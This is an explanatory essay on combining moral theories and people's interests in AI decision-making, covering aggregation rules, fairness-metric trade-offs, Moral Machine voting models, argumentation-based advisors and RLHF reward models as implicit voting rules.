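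Ecoffet and Lehman connect this failure to Arrow's theorem and suggest that it may be unavoidable. But the property they tested concerns adding an action to the menu, whereas Arrow's theorem uses the condition about changes in voters' rankings. An agent could normalise each theory once, over a fixed list of possible situations, and keep those weights when its menu changes. This would satisfy the Pareto condition and the property they tested without letting one theory dictate the result, but someone would have to choose the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest another repair, in which an option is left out when measuring the spread if a single other option is better according to every theory. This would remove doomsday from the calculation.

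Ecoffet and Lehman reject choosing a theory at random at each step, with probability equal to its credence, because the agent would almost certainly take a disastrous action eventually, even if only a very unlikely theory favoured it.

These tests are useful for finding faults, but they are small. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, used only two theories at a time and wrote the scores by hand. An agent in the real world would also need to recognise lies and harms before it could score them.

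### Can the agent go against every theory?

Variance voting meets the Pareto condition because it gives each theory a positive weight that is the same for every option. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) question whether that weight should be fixed, because they think an agent should trust a theory less for options it evaluates unreliably.

Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either scarce insulin or an unconscious patient, but not both. It has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise. The robot has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable, but it can easily apply the rule about saving lives to the patient.

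For each room, the robot multiplies each credence by a reliability factor (0.1 for calculations and 1 for the rule), then rescales the credences to add up to 1.

| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected score | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room by one point, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with any adjustment method that can produce every possible set of credences, if the combining rule is sensitive enough to those credences, as expected choiceworthiness is.

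Szabo and Modgil defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the right room gets a higher expected score because most of its weight is on the theory that gives high scores. They conclude that the Pareto condition is not always a reasonable demand.

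The analogy is weaker than it looks because an admission rate means the same thing in every department, whereas a score of 3 on one theory and a score of 1 on another may not be comparable. The robot chooses the right room because its score of 3 on two-level utilitarianism counts for more than the left room's score of 1 on act utilitarianism, but nothing in either theory justifies that comparison. If we subtract 3 from both two-level scores, the left room still scores one point higher on that theory, but the expected scores become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for every option, subtracting a constant from one theory's scores could never change the choice.

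The Berkeley case can also support the opposite conclusion. Each department's figures are better evidence of whether it treated women unfairly than the combined figure is. Similarly, the separate theories' verdicts might be better evidence about the rooms than the combined score.

Szabo and Modgil are right that the agreement between the theories may be worth little here, since both rely on the same doubtful prediction that the blockade will continue. But the robot can include that doubt in the scores without changing the credences. Suppose it thinks the blockade has a 60% chance of ending soon, and that the left room would then score two points less on each theory. The left room's expected scores fall to −0.2 and 2.8, below the right room's 0 and 3. Both theories now favour saving the patient, so the robot can do so without violating the Pareto condition.

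## How should benefits and harms to different people be combined?

The firefighting robot had to choose between one patient and a supply of insulin that other people might need. Even an agent that is certain of its moral theory can't make such a choice unless the theory has a rule for combining effects on different people.

Suppose scheduling software divides a care robot's time among three residents. A score measures how well each person's week goes, and zero means a week that is neither good nor bad for them.

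| Plan | Maya | Noor | Otto | Sum | Average | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 36 | 37 | 12.3 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 9 | 22 | 7.3 | 4 | 8 |

Five common rules rank the plans as follows:

- **Sum:** A, B, C, D.
- **Average:** A, B, C, D.
- **Maximin**, which looks only at the worst-off person: C and D tie, then B, then A.
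- **Leximin**, which breaks ties in maximin by looking at the next worst-off person, and so on: D, C, B, A.
- **Priority weighting**, as in prioritarianism, here by adding square roots: B, then C and D tie, then A.

Leximin ranks the plans in the reverse order of the sum. The sum and the average rank them the same way because every plan involves the same three people. If plan A also allowed the home to admit a fourth resident with a score of 3, its sum would rise to 40 but its average would fall to 10, below plan B's.

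The rules also require different information. Using the sum requires knowing that a one-point gain means as much for Maya as for Otto. Leximin requires knowing only who is worse off than whom, which a nurse could probably judge more easily.

### Should five lives outweigh one?

The sum, the average and priority weighting all add up benefits to different people. Taurek (1977) argues in *Should the Numbers Count?* that we should not do this. An agent has a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks a friend of David's who owned it could therefore give it to him. But if five deaths were simply worse than one, the friend would have a duty to prevent them, and merely liking David could hardly cancel that duty. Taurek concludes that there is no such duty. If all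 six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each of them a 50% chance of survival, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side.

Taurek's main idea is that losses do not add up across people. Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, and none would lose more because four others died too. Taurek does not value people the way he might value objects in a fire, where five may be worth five times as much as one.

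Taurek also thinks that we may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, because the owner of the arm would be permitted to make that choice. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that this assumes that what we ought to do is the same as what the owner ought to do. But the owner would lose their own arm by saving the other person's life, while we would lose nothing. A machine that dispenses a hospital's drugs would also lose nothing, and it doesn't own the drugs. Taurek accepts that an army doctor must give the army's supply of a drug to five soldiers rather than to a foreign friend. But if all six people are patients with an equal claim on the drug, Taurek's argument that losses do not add up still applies.

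Thomas Scanlon also objects to adding up benefits and harms across people, but reaches a less extreme conclusion. On Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's example of a choice between giving an innocent person electric shocks and interrupting a sports broadcast that millions are enjoying. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as that person's, so the broadcast has to stop.

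Scanlon nevertheless thinks that an agent should save the larger of two groups facing death. According to Tomlin (2017) in *On Limited Aggregation*, Scanlon argues that otherwise the agent would not give each person's claim the same moral force. If a person on one side balances a person on the other, an extra person on either side should make a difference. Critics have questioned whether this reasoning avoids adding claims together.

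### When a lottery is fair

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that Taurek's coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. But Broome thinks the agent should save the five without a toss, because the greater good overrides fairness.

*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that fairness can be perfect even if all the candidates get nothing. If a machine could give a drug either to one person or to five others, it would therefore treat all six fairly by pouring the drug away, so fairness cannot be the only consideration. A designer who accepts Broome's view still has to decide how many lives to give up for fairness. Tossing a coin between one person and five saves three people on average, two fewer than saving the five. With one person against two, it saves 1.5 on average, only half a life fewer than saving the two.

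When the numbers are equal, as with Ann and Bob and the last dose of a drug, tossing a coin doesn't reduce the number of lives saved. Broome argued in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that a utilitarian approach to such cases is inadequate. Such cases also cause trouble for the economist John Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare. Harsanyi assumed that each person and a social planner maximise expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. He proved that the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

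But suppose the planner is indifferent between saving Ann and saving Bob and prefers a coin toss to either. This planner is not maximising expected utility, because the toss has the same expected utility as saving either of them. Bradley and Stefansson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, observe that the common judgement in favour of lotteries therefore undermines Harsanyi's argument. A utilitarian can again count unfairness as part of the outcome, but then the planner's ranking no longer depends only on each person's welfare.

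### Adding up only comparable claims

Many people think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle called *Aggregate Relevant Claims* that gives these answers:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it.
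2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve proposes that a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if the person who has it, being as partial to themselves as morality allows, could put it first. Paraplegia is relevant to death because someone may save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life. A headache is not relevant to death, since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

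Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. About 64% said that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, as maximin implies, and only 4% gave the utilitarian answer that both could. There is some evidence from public policy too. In 1990, officials in Oregon recommended, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, that the state's health programme for poor people prioritise capping teeth over treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

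The principle makes an agent's choice depend on options it will not take. Suppose that a thousand paraplegias outweigh one death and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias, but a lost finger is not relevant to a death. If an agent can prevent either the paraplegias or the lost fingers, it should prevent the lost fingers. If saving one person from death were a third option, the fingers would no longer count, and the agent should prevent the paraplegias.

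Voorhoeve compares this to having a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker and go on living alone. But if a friend also asks to stay, and you have promised to return a favour, it would be wrong to go on living alone, though you may take in the asylum seeker instead of the friend.

The comparison only partly works. In the spare-room case, removing the friend's request makes living alone permissible again, and taking in the asylum seeker is permissible throughout. In the medical case, removing the option of preventing the death makes it wrong to prevent the paraplegias, although doing so was required before. Only the medical case violates the Chernoff condition. Kamm's disputed case of the bystander and the trolley would be a closer comparison.

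### Mixed groups and repeated choices

Tomlin raises a different problem for groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and a hundred mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, but mild impairments are not relevant to death. A lifeboat is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairment rather than ten others from severe impairment. The crew then hears that someone among the hundred is dying. If the strongest claim in either group decides which claims are relevant, the mild impairments stop counting. The ten severe impairments outweigh the single death, so the lifeboat has to turn around to save the ten and leave the dying person behind.

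We could avoid this by comparing each claim only with claims in the other group. Suppose the choice is now between saving one person from death and saving ten from severe impairments, and the ten claims together narrowly outweigh the one. We then add one person facing a mild impairment to the first group and a billion such people to the second. The one added person's claim counts because the strongest claim in the other group is to avoid a severe impairment, but the billion added claims don't count because someone in the other group faces death. The one added person can therefore change the decision in favour of the first group. Tomlin considers two further versions, finds similar faults in them, and fears that no version can avoid them all.

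Agents that make many decisions face another difficulty. Joe Horton argues that we should cure a headache even at a tiny risk of killing someone, since people already drive to fetch aspirin for others. An agent that does this often enough, as a fleet of delivery robots easily could, will probably cause a death for the sake of curing many headaches, which the partial view forbids as a single choice.

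Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Suppose that arms outweigh lives at twenty to one and fingers outweigh arms at twenty to one, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. An agent has to make three choices:

| Day | First option | Second option | Agent saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
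| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

Each choice follows the rule, but choosing the first option every time would have saved exactly twice as many lives, arms and fingers.

Wu defends the partial view by rejecting the principles that extend verdicts about single choices to a series of choices. These principles also fail in ordinary cases. Someone who finds coffee and tea hard to compare may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar one day, and coffee over tea plus a dollar the next. Both choices seem permissible, but the opposite choices would have left the person two dollars better off. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* likewise accepts that the result can reverse when two losing groups are combined and compared with the two winning groups combined, but denies that this is devastating.

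The drinks example does not seem enough to excuse the agent's choices in the islands example. The drinker loses their own two dollars, but the agent's choices make other people lose a life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. An agent that knows about all three choices in advance could plan them together. A triage system that receives one case at a time cannot, but its operators could look for such losses by adding up its decisions afterwards.

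### Four "minimal" conditions

Baum and Slavkovik place this kind of combination under moral evaluation in their three-stage model. They set four conditions, which they call "minimal and widely accepted", for any rule that combines a list of moral values into one. In the table, zero is the neutral value.

| Condition | Requirement | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | A single value stays the same | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
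| Neutrality | Adding a neutral value makes no difference | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Positive responsiveness | Adding a positive value raises the result | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Pareto | Raising one value never lowers the result | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A list containing only 4 has an average and a minimum of 4. If we add a 0, the average falls to 2 and the minimum to 0. If we add a 1 instead, the average falls to 2.5 and the minimum to 1.

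The case for positive responsiveness depends on what the numbers measure. If the 1 is a small benefit to a second person, it would be strange for it to make the result worse. But if the 1 is the second person's level of welfare, someone who cares most about the worst-off has a reason to prefer a world where everyone is at 4. So does someone who favors the highest average welfare, if the second person is added to the population. The condition therefore rules out two well-known ethical views, and defending it would require an argument against them.

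Idempotence is much less controversial. Adding square roots violates it, because a single 4 becomes 2. If we square the sum, a single 4 stays at 4, and the rule meets all four conditions for scores of zero and above. Squaring doesn't change how plans rank, so idempotence affects only the units.

Baum and Slavkovik leave out anonymity, the condition that the order of the values should not matter, because how compelling it is may depend on how we interpret the values. That reason would also apply to neutrality and positive responsiveness. All five rules in the care-home example satisfy anonymity, which suggests that it has a better claim to be a minimal condition.

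Even the methods in the content-moderation example do not meet the conditions. If favourable, neutral and unfavourable marks score 1, 0 and −1, counting only the favourable marks gives a single unfavourable mark a result of 0 instead of −1, which violates idempotence. The priority rule violates positive responsiveness, because adding a less decisive favourable mark does not change the result.

No rule, not even the sum, can meet all four conditions if moral values lie between 0 and 1 inclusive, as Baum and Slavkovik suggest they could. Idempotence requires a single value of 1 to give a result of 1. Positive responsiveness requires the result to rise above 1 when another positive value is added, which the scale does not allow.

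A designer can solve this by allowing scores of any size or by excluding the end points of the scale. On a scale between −1 and 1 that excludes both ends, combining *a* and *b* as (*a* + *b*)/(1 + *ab*) meets all four conditions. Two scores of 0.5 combine to give 0.8, and further positive scores bring the result closer to 1 without reaching it.

Requiring a rule to return a number for each option excludes Voorhoeve's partial view even before we apply the four conditions. According to his principle, a thousand paraplegias outweigh a death, a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias, and a death outweighs a billion lost fingers. We cannot reproduce all three verdicts by giving each option a single number, because the first two would require a billion lost fingers to outweigh a death. Baum and Slavkovik acknowledge a more basic disagreement with Taurek, and say that their conditions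 apply if we are to combine values at all.

### Dividing risk on the road

Designers of self-driving cars have used several of these rules. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) draws on John Rawls's idea that fair principles are the ones people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. The algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and applies maximin to those chances.

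Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that this gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. An invented example shows how much difference that can make:

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's chance of survival | Chance for each of five pedestrians | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50% | 99% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Swerve | 99% | 51% | 51% | 2.46 |

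Maximin and leximin both select swerving because its lowest chance of survival is one percentage point higher, even though swerving leads to more than four times as many expected deaths. Voorhoeve's principle would select braking, because there are five pedestrians and each has a claim nearly as strong as the cyclist's.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, combine several principles in one planner. For each possible path, the planner estimates the probability and severity of harm to each road user. It then takes account of the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger and a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. This approach covers ordinary driving as well as crashes. That is an advantage over work based on trolley problems,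 because a car divides risk among other people whenever it overtakes a bicycle.

Combining principles avoids the extreme result in the example. If a planner scores each manoeuvre by a weighted average of its expected deaths and the highest individual risk of death, it brakes unless the second factor has more than about 99.5% of the weight. But somebody has to choose the weights, and although simulations can show how the weights divide risk among road users, they can't show which division is fair. Some weights can also lead a planner to make one person worse off without helping anyone. For example, if a planner adds the total risk to a penalty for differences in risk between two people, and the penalty has the larger weight, it can prefer to put the safer person in more danger without making the other any safer. This violates the Pareto condition, the least controversial of the four on ethical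 grounds.

### When error rates cannot all be equal

Fairness research often compares groups rather than individuals. Suppose software predicts which defendants will reoffend and flags them to a judge. Its *precision* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Its *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders it fails to flag, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Requiring all three to be the same for every group may seem fair.

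Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is generally impossible when the groups reoffend at different rates. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Take two groups of 1,000 people, and suppose that the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

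| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

People in group 1 who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such people in group 2. Better software cannot change this while the precision, the miss rates and the groups' reoffending rates stay the same.

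To bring the false-positive rate in group 1 down to 0.05, the designer has to change the miss rate or the precision. If the precision stays at 0.8, the miss rate in that group rises to 0.8, so the software finds only 100 of the 500 reoffenders. If the miss rate stays at 0.2, the precision has to rise to about 0.94, which requires better predictions. The designer could instead equalize the false-positive rates by raising group 2's to 0.20 at the same miss rate, but this would wrongly flag 120 more people in group 2 and cut the precision there to 0.5, without helping anyone in group 1.

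The conditions address complaints from different people. Equal precision means that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Equal false-positive rates mean that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups. If people tend to offend against members of their own group, equal miss rates matter most to possible victims.

To choose between these conditions, someone has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is and who has the strongest complaint about it. If the judge jails everyone the software flags, a wrong flag can put an innocent person in jail, so there is strong reason to care about false-positive rates. If a flag only leads to an offer of job training, a wrong flag does little harm, and missing people who need help matters more. The designer also has to ask where the reoffending rates come from. If police arrest members of group 1 more often for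 the same behaviour, some people in group 1 who count as correctly flagged may have done nothing worse than people in group 2 who count as law-abiding.

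## What happens when people's moral judgments are put to a vote?

A designer can ask the public whose complaint is strongest instead of deciding alone. The best-known source of answers is the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should kill. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used these answers to build a system that chooses in new dilemmas. They intend it as a last resort, for dilemmas that neither engineering nor the law resolves.

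The system has four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The data contain 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Every option has 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are female doctors, elderly men or dogs.
2. **Model each voter.** A program gives each feature a weight for each voter, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its features. The model allows for inconsistent answers. If option A scores one point more than option B, the voter picks A about 84% of the time.
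3. **Summarise.** The program averages the weights over all the voters.
4. **Choose.** In a dilemma, the car scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest.

The summary model is also inconsistent, so it produces different rankings of the options with different probabilities. In the last step, Noothigattu and colleagues treat these rankings as votes, so that a ranking with a probability of 10% counts as a tenth of the votes. They prove that the highest-scoring option then wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The car can therefore choose the highest-scoring option without running a vote.

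### Swap-dominance

The proof uses a relation called *swap-dominance*. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with three options:

| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking, swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35% | B, A, C | 35% |
| A, C, B | 10% | B, C, A | 10% |
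| C, A, B | 10% | C, B, A | 0% |

A swap-dominates B because each number on the left is at least as large as the one beside it on the right. A and B both swap-dominate C. Because A swap-dominates B, almost every familiar voting rule selects B only if it also selects A.

A rule can respect it and still be inconsistent across menus. Suppose the option that the most voters rank first wins, and A and B tie at 45% each. If we delete C, A beats B by 55% to 45%, so B no longer ties for first because a less popular option disappeared. This violates the Arrow choice condition, which Noothigattu and colleagues call *stability*. They prove that, for electorates generated by a model like theirs, stability holds for both the Borda rule and Copeland's rule, which selects the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes.

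A car that scores options with fixed weights ranks any two of them the same way whatever the alternatives. It therefore can't reproduce the common verdicts in Horton's case of the two children or Kamm's case of the bystander, which depend on what other options exist. Most people might endorse such verdicts about cars too, but the Moral Machine couldn't have detected this because it showed only two options at a time.

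### What the agreement rate measures

To test the summary, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the Borda winners from the individual voter models, which they estimated by sampling. The choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

Averaging voters' models can give a different result from letting the models vote. Suppose two voters' models favour option A by one point each and a third voter's model favours B by three points. The average favours B by a third of a point, so the averaged model picks B. If the models vote, the first two each choose A 84% of the time and the third almost never does, which gives A about 56% of the votes. Averaging gives more influence to voters with large weights, which in this model mean consistent answers. Voters who answer carelessly therefore lose influence, but so do voters who are honestly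 torn.

The agreement rate measures only how faithfully the summary represents the voter models, which may not represent the voters well. In simulations with ten features and 20 voters, the learned models gave the same winner as the voters' true weights 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The Moral Machine has more than twice as many features and only about 14 comparisons per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few, and report that later work improved the predictions by letting the models learn from one another's data.

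Matching the voters' judgments perfectly would not make a system's choices morally correct. If most visitors would rather kill a large man than an athlete, a system that follows their judgments will kill the large man. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. The features in their model also leave out how likely each person is to die, which a real car would have to estimate.

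### When voting rules agree

Voting rules often disagree, so a designer who picks one seems to need a reason. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, examine two ways in which one option can be collectively better than another:

- A **majority-dominates** B if at least as many people prefer A to B as prefer B to A.
- A **position-dominates** B if at least as many people rank A first as rank B first, at least as many rank A in their top two, and so on down the ranking.

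These can conflict. In one of their examples, the voters divide as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats both B and C by six votes to five. But five people rank B first and only four rank A first, and nine rank B in their top two, compared with eight for A. Copeland's rule selects A, and the Borda rule selects B by 14 points to 12.

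Fioravanti and colleagues call a rule *efficient* if, whenever it selects an option, it also selects every option that dominates that one. All rules that award points by position, including Borda, are efficient for position-dominance. Efficiency is harder to achieve for majority-dominance because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Seven well-known rules fail to achieve it, including Kemeny's, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings.

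The conflict disappears if each option has a single underlying score and voters' rankings come from adding certain common kinds of random noise to the scores. Both relations then rank the options by score, and the seven rules select the same winner as Borda. Fioravanti and colleagues also prove that a rule is stable if it meets a stricter version of efficiency and if the relation it respects ranks the options in the same order on every menu. Many standard rules meet both conditions.

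They present this agreement as good for designers, who can defend one decision by citing the virtues of many rules. But the rules agree because of the model. No set of scores with this kind of noise would generate the 11 voters above, and a real population could easily be divided in the same way. When a designer replaces the population with one average voter plus noise, the averaging settles most of the disagreement before any voting rule is applied, so an evaluator should examine the averaging most closely.

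The stability theorem also covers less than the example used to illustrate it suggests. In the example, a car with no pedestrians in front of it should make the same choice whether it carries three passengers or two. But stability only concerns removing options. Removing a passenger changes the options themselves, and the theorem does not prevent that from reversing the choice.

### Who loses when weights are averaged

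*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the averaging step with a mathematical model. The population is split into a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and both groups' weights have the same overall size. The options vary equally in every direction, so the angle between the two sets of weights determines how often the groups disagree. At 60 degrees, for example, they disagree on a third of comparisons.

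If everybody reports their weights honestly, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. The model gives these figures for the share of disputes that the minority wins:

| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on 1/3 of comparisons | On 1/2 | On 2/3 | On 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 21% | 13% |
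| 40% | 39% | 37% | 34% | 26% |

Whether this is unfair depends on what averaging is compared with. It is better for the minority than a direct vote on each dispute, which the majority would win every time. But it still gives the least protection to minorities whose values differ most from everyone else's.

Dishonest reporting makes things worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals the majority's true weights. Against a 30% minority, the majority never needs to tilt its report more than about 25 degrees from those weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, an equilibrium exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86% of comparisons. Members of a group don't have to conspire,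 as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

The model is simple, and Moral Machine visitors did not report weights directly. They would have had to work out which answers moved the average their way. People would have more reason to try this if real cars used the results.

Feffer and colleagues also consider other ways to combine the weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then always wins, even when everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one randomly chosen person lets the minority win exactly in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. If a fleet drew a new person for every crash, two identical crashes could kill different people, and the victims' families could be given no explanation other than the random draw.

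### Arguments instead of votes

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) reject majority polls for moral decisions. They propose a moral advisor in which each stakeholder has a software representative that supplies norms and arguments. The advisor works out which arguments defeat which, then looks for a set that can all be accepted together.

In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on whether to call the police:

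| | Source | Argument | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | This is bad behaviour, so tell us, and once we know, don't call the police | B |
| B | Law | A minor smoking marijuana is illegal, so call the police | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not report customers unless the law requires it | B |
| D | Teenager | If the use is medical, it does not count as illegal | B |
| E | Sensors | The use is recreational | D |

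The advisor proceeds as follows:

1. E defeats D, because D assumes medical use and the sensors show otherwise.
2. Two sets of arguments can now stand together. One contains B and E, and the other contains A, C and E.
3. The advisor compares the values behind the two sets, using a fixed order of priority: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, benefit to customers, health.
4. B rests on legality, and no value behind A or C ranks as high, so the home calls the police.

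A vote would have gone the other way, because the parents and the manufacturer outnumber the law. It would also have missed the exception in the manufacturer's norm, under which the manufacturer arguably has no objection to a report the law requires. If the sensors had not ruled out medical use, D would have defeated B, and the home would not have called the police. The advisor can show the family these reasons, whereas the average-weight car can only show them a score.

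But the outcome depends on the order of values. If autonomy came first, the parents would win. It also depends on how the sets of values are compared. The method used above checks whether each value in one set has a match ranked at least as high in the other. Liao and colleagues also consider a method that compares the lowest-ranked values, and by that method the two sets tie, because health is the lowest value in both. They take the order of values as given and suggest that certification authorities might supply it, or users when little is at stake. They also warn that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

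*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a version of Jiminy that postpones this choice. The advisor first checks whether the arguments alone resolve the conflict. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and checks whether their joint knowledge resolves it. Only then does it apply rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context, and someone still has to write those rules. The approach also suits a few organised stakeholders better than a million individuals, and people without a representative, such as a friend smoking in the same room, have no say.

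### Training a language model is also a vote

Developers of language models have combined people's judgments on a large scale, often without choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the two rewards.

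*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this procedure implicitly uses a voting rule called Borda count, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any rewards. Borda count ranks each response by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over everyone who judges. The result concerns *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging.

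Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes, that hearing about the grant is worth 10 to each of them, and that everyone else loses 1 in wasted time. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons with other content, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, because a comparison does not record how strong a preference is.

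Borda counting also rewards lying. In the earlier example of five people ranking three plans, A wins if the two who favour B rank A second, but B wins if they lie and rank A last.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of possible rewards for each response. The range is wide where people's judgments conflict. In their data, some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested how often the models preferred harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. The standard model did so in 25.1% of cases. A model that scored each response near the bottom of its range did so in 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

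### When everyone agrees and still loses

The Borda rule at least satisfies the Pareto condition. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that a reward model can violate even this condition if it has to score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this version of their counterexample, two of the three judges value detail and clarity equally, and the third only wants responses to be short.

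| Response | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two judges rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A. The judges therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. Detail alone can produce this spacing, so the reward model gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and clarity a weight of zero.

If we add a near copy of C with a detail score of −0.01 and a clarity score of 0.02, all three judges prefer it to C. One prefers it because it is shorter, and the other two because the gain in clarity outweighs the lost detail. The reward model scores it lower than C because it has less detail. Ge and colleagues add near copies of all three responses to the training data, but the copies hardly change the fit. The model also fails *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires it to reproduce the majority's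 ranking whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking that the model can express.

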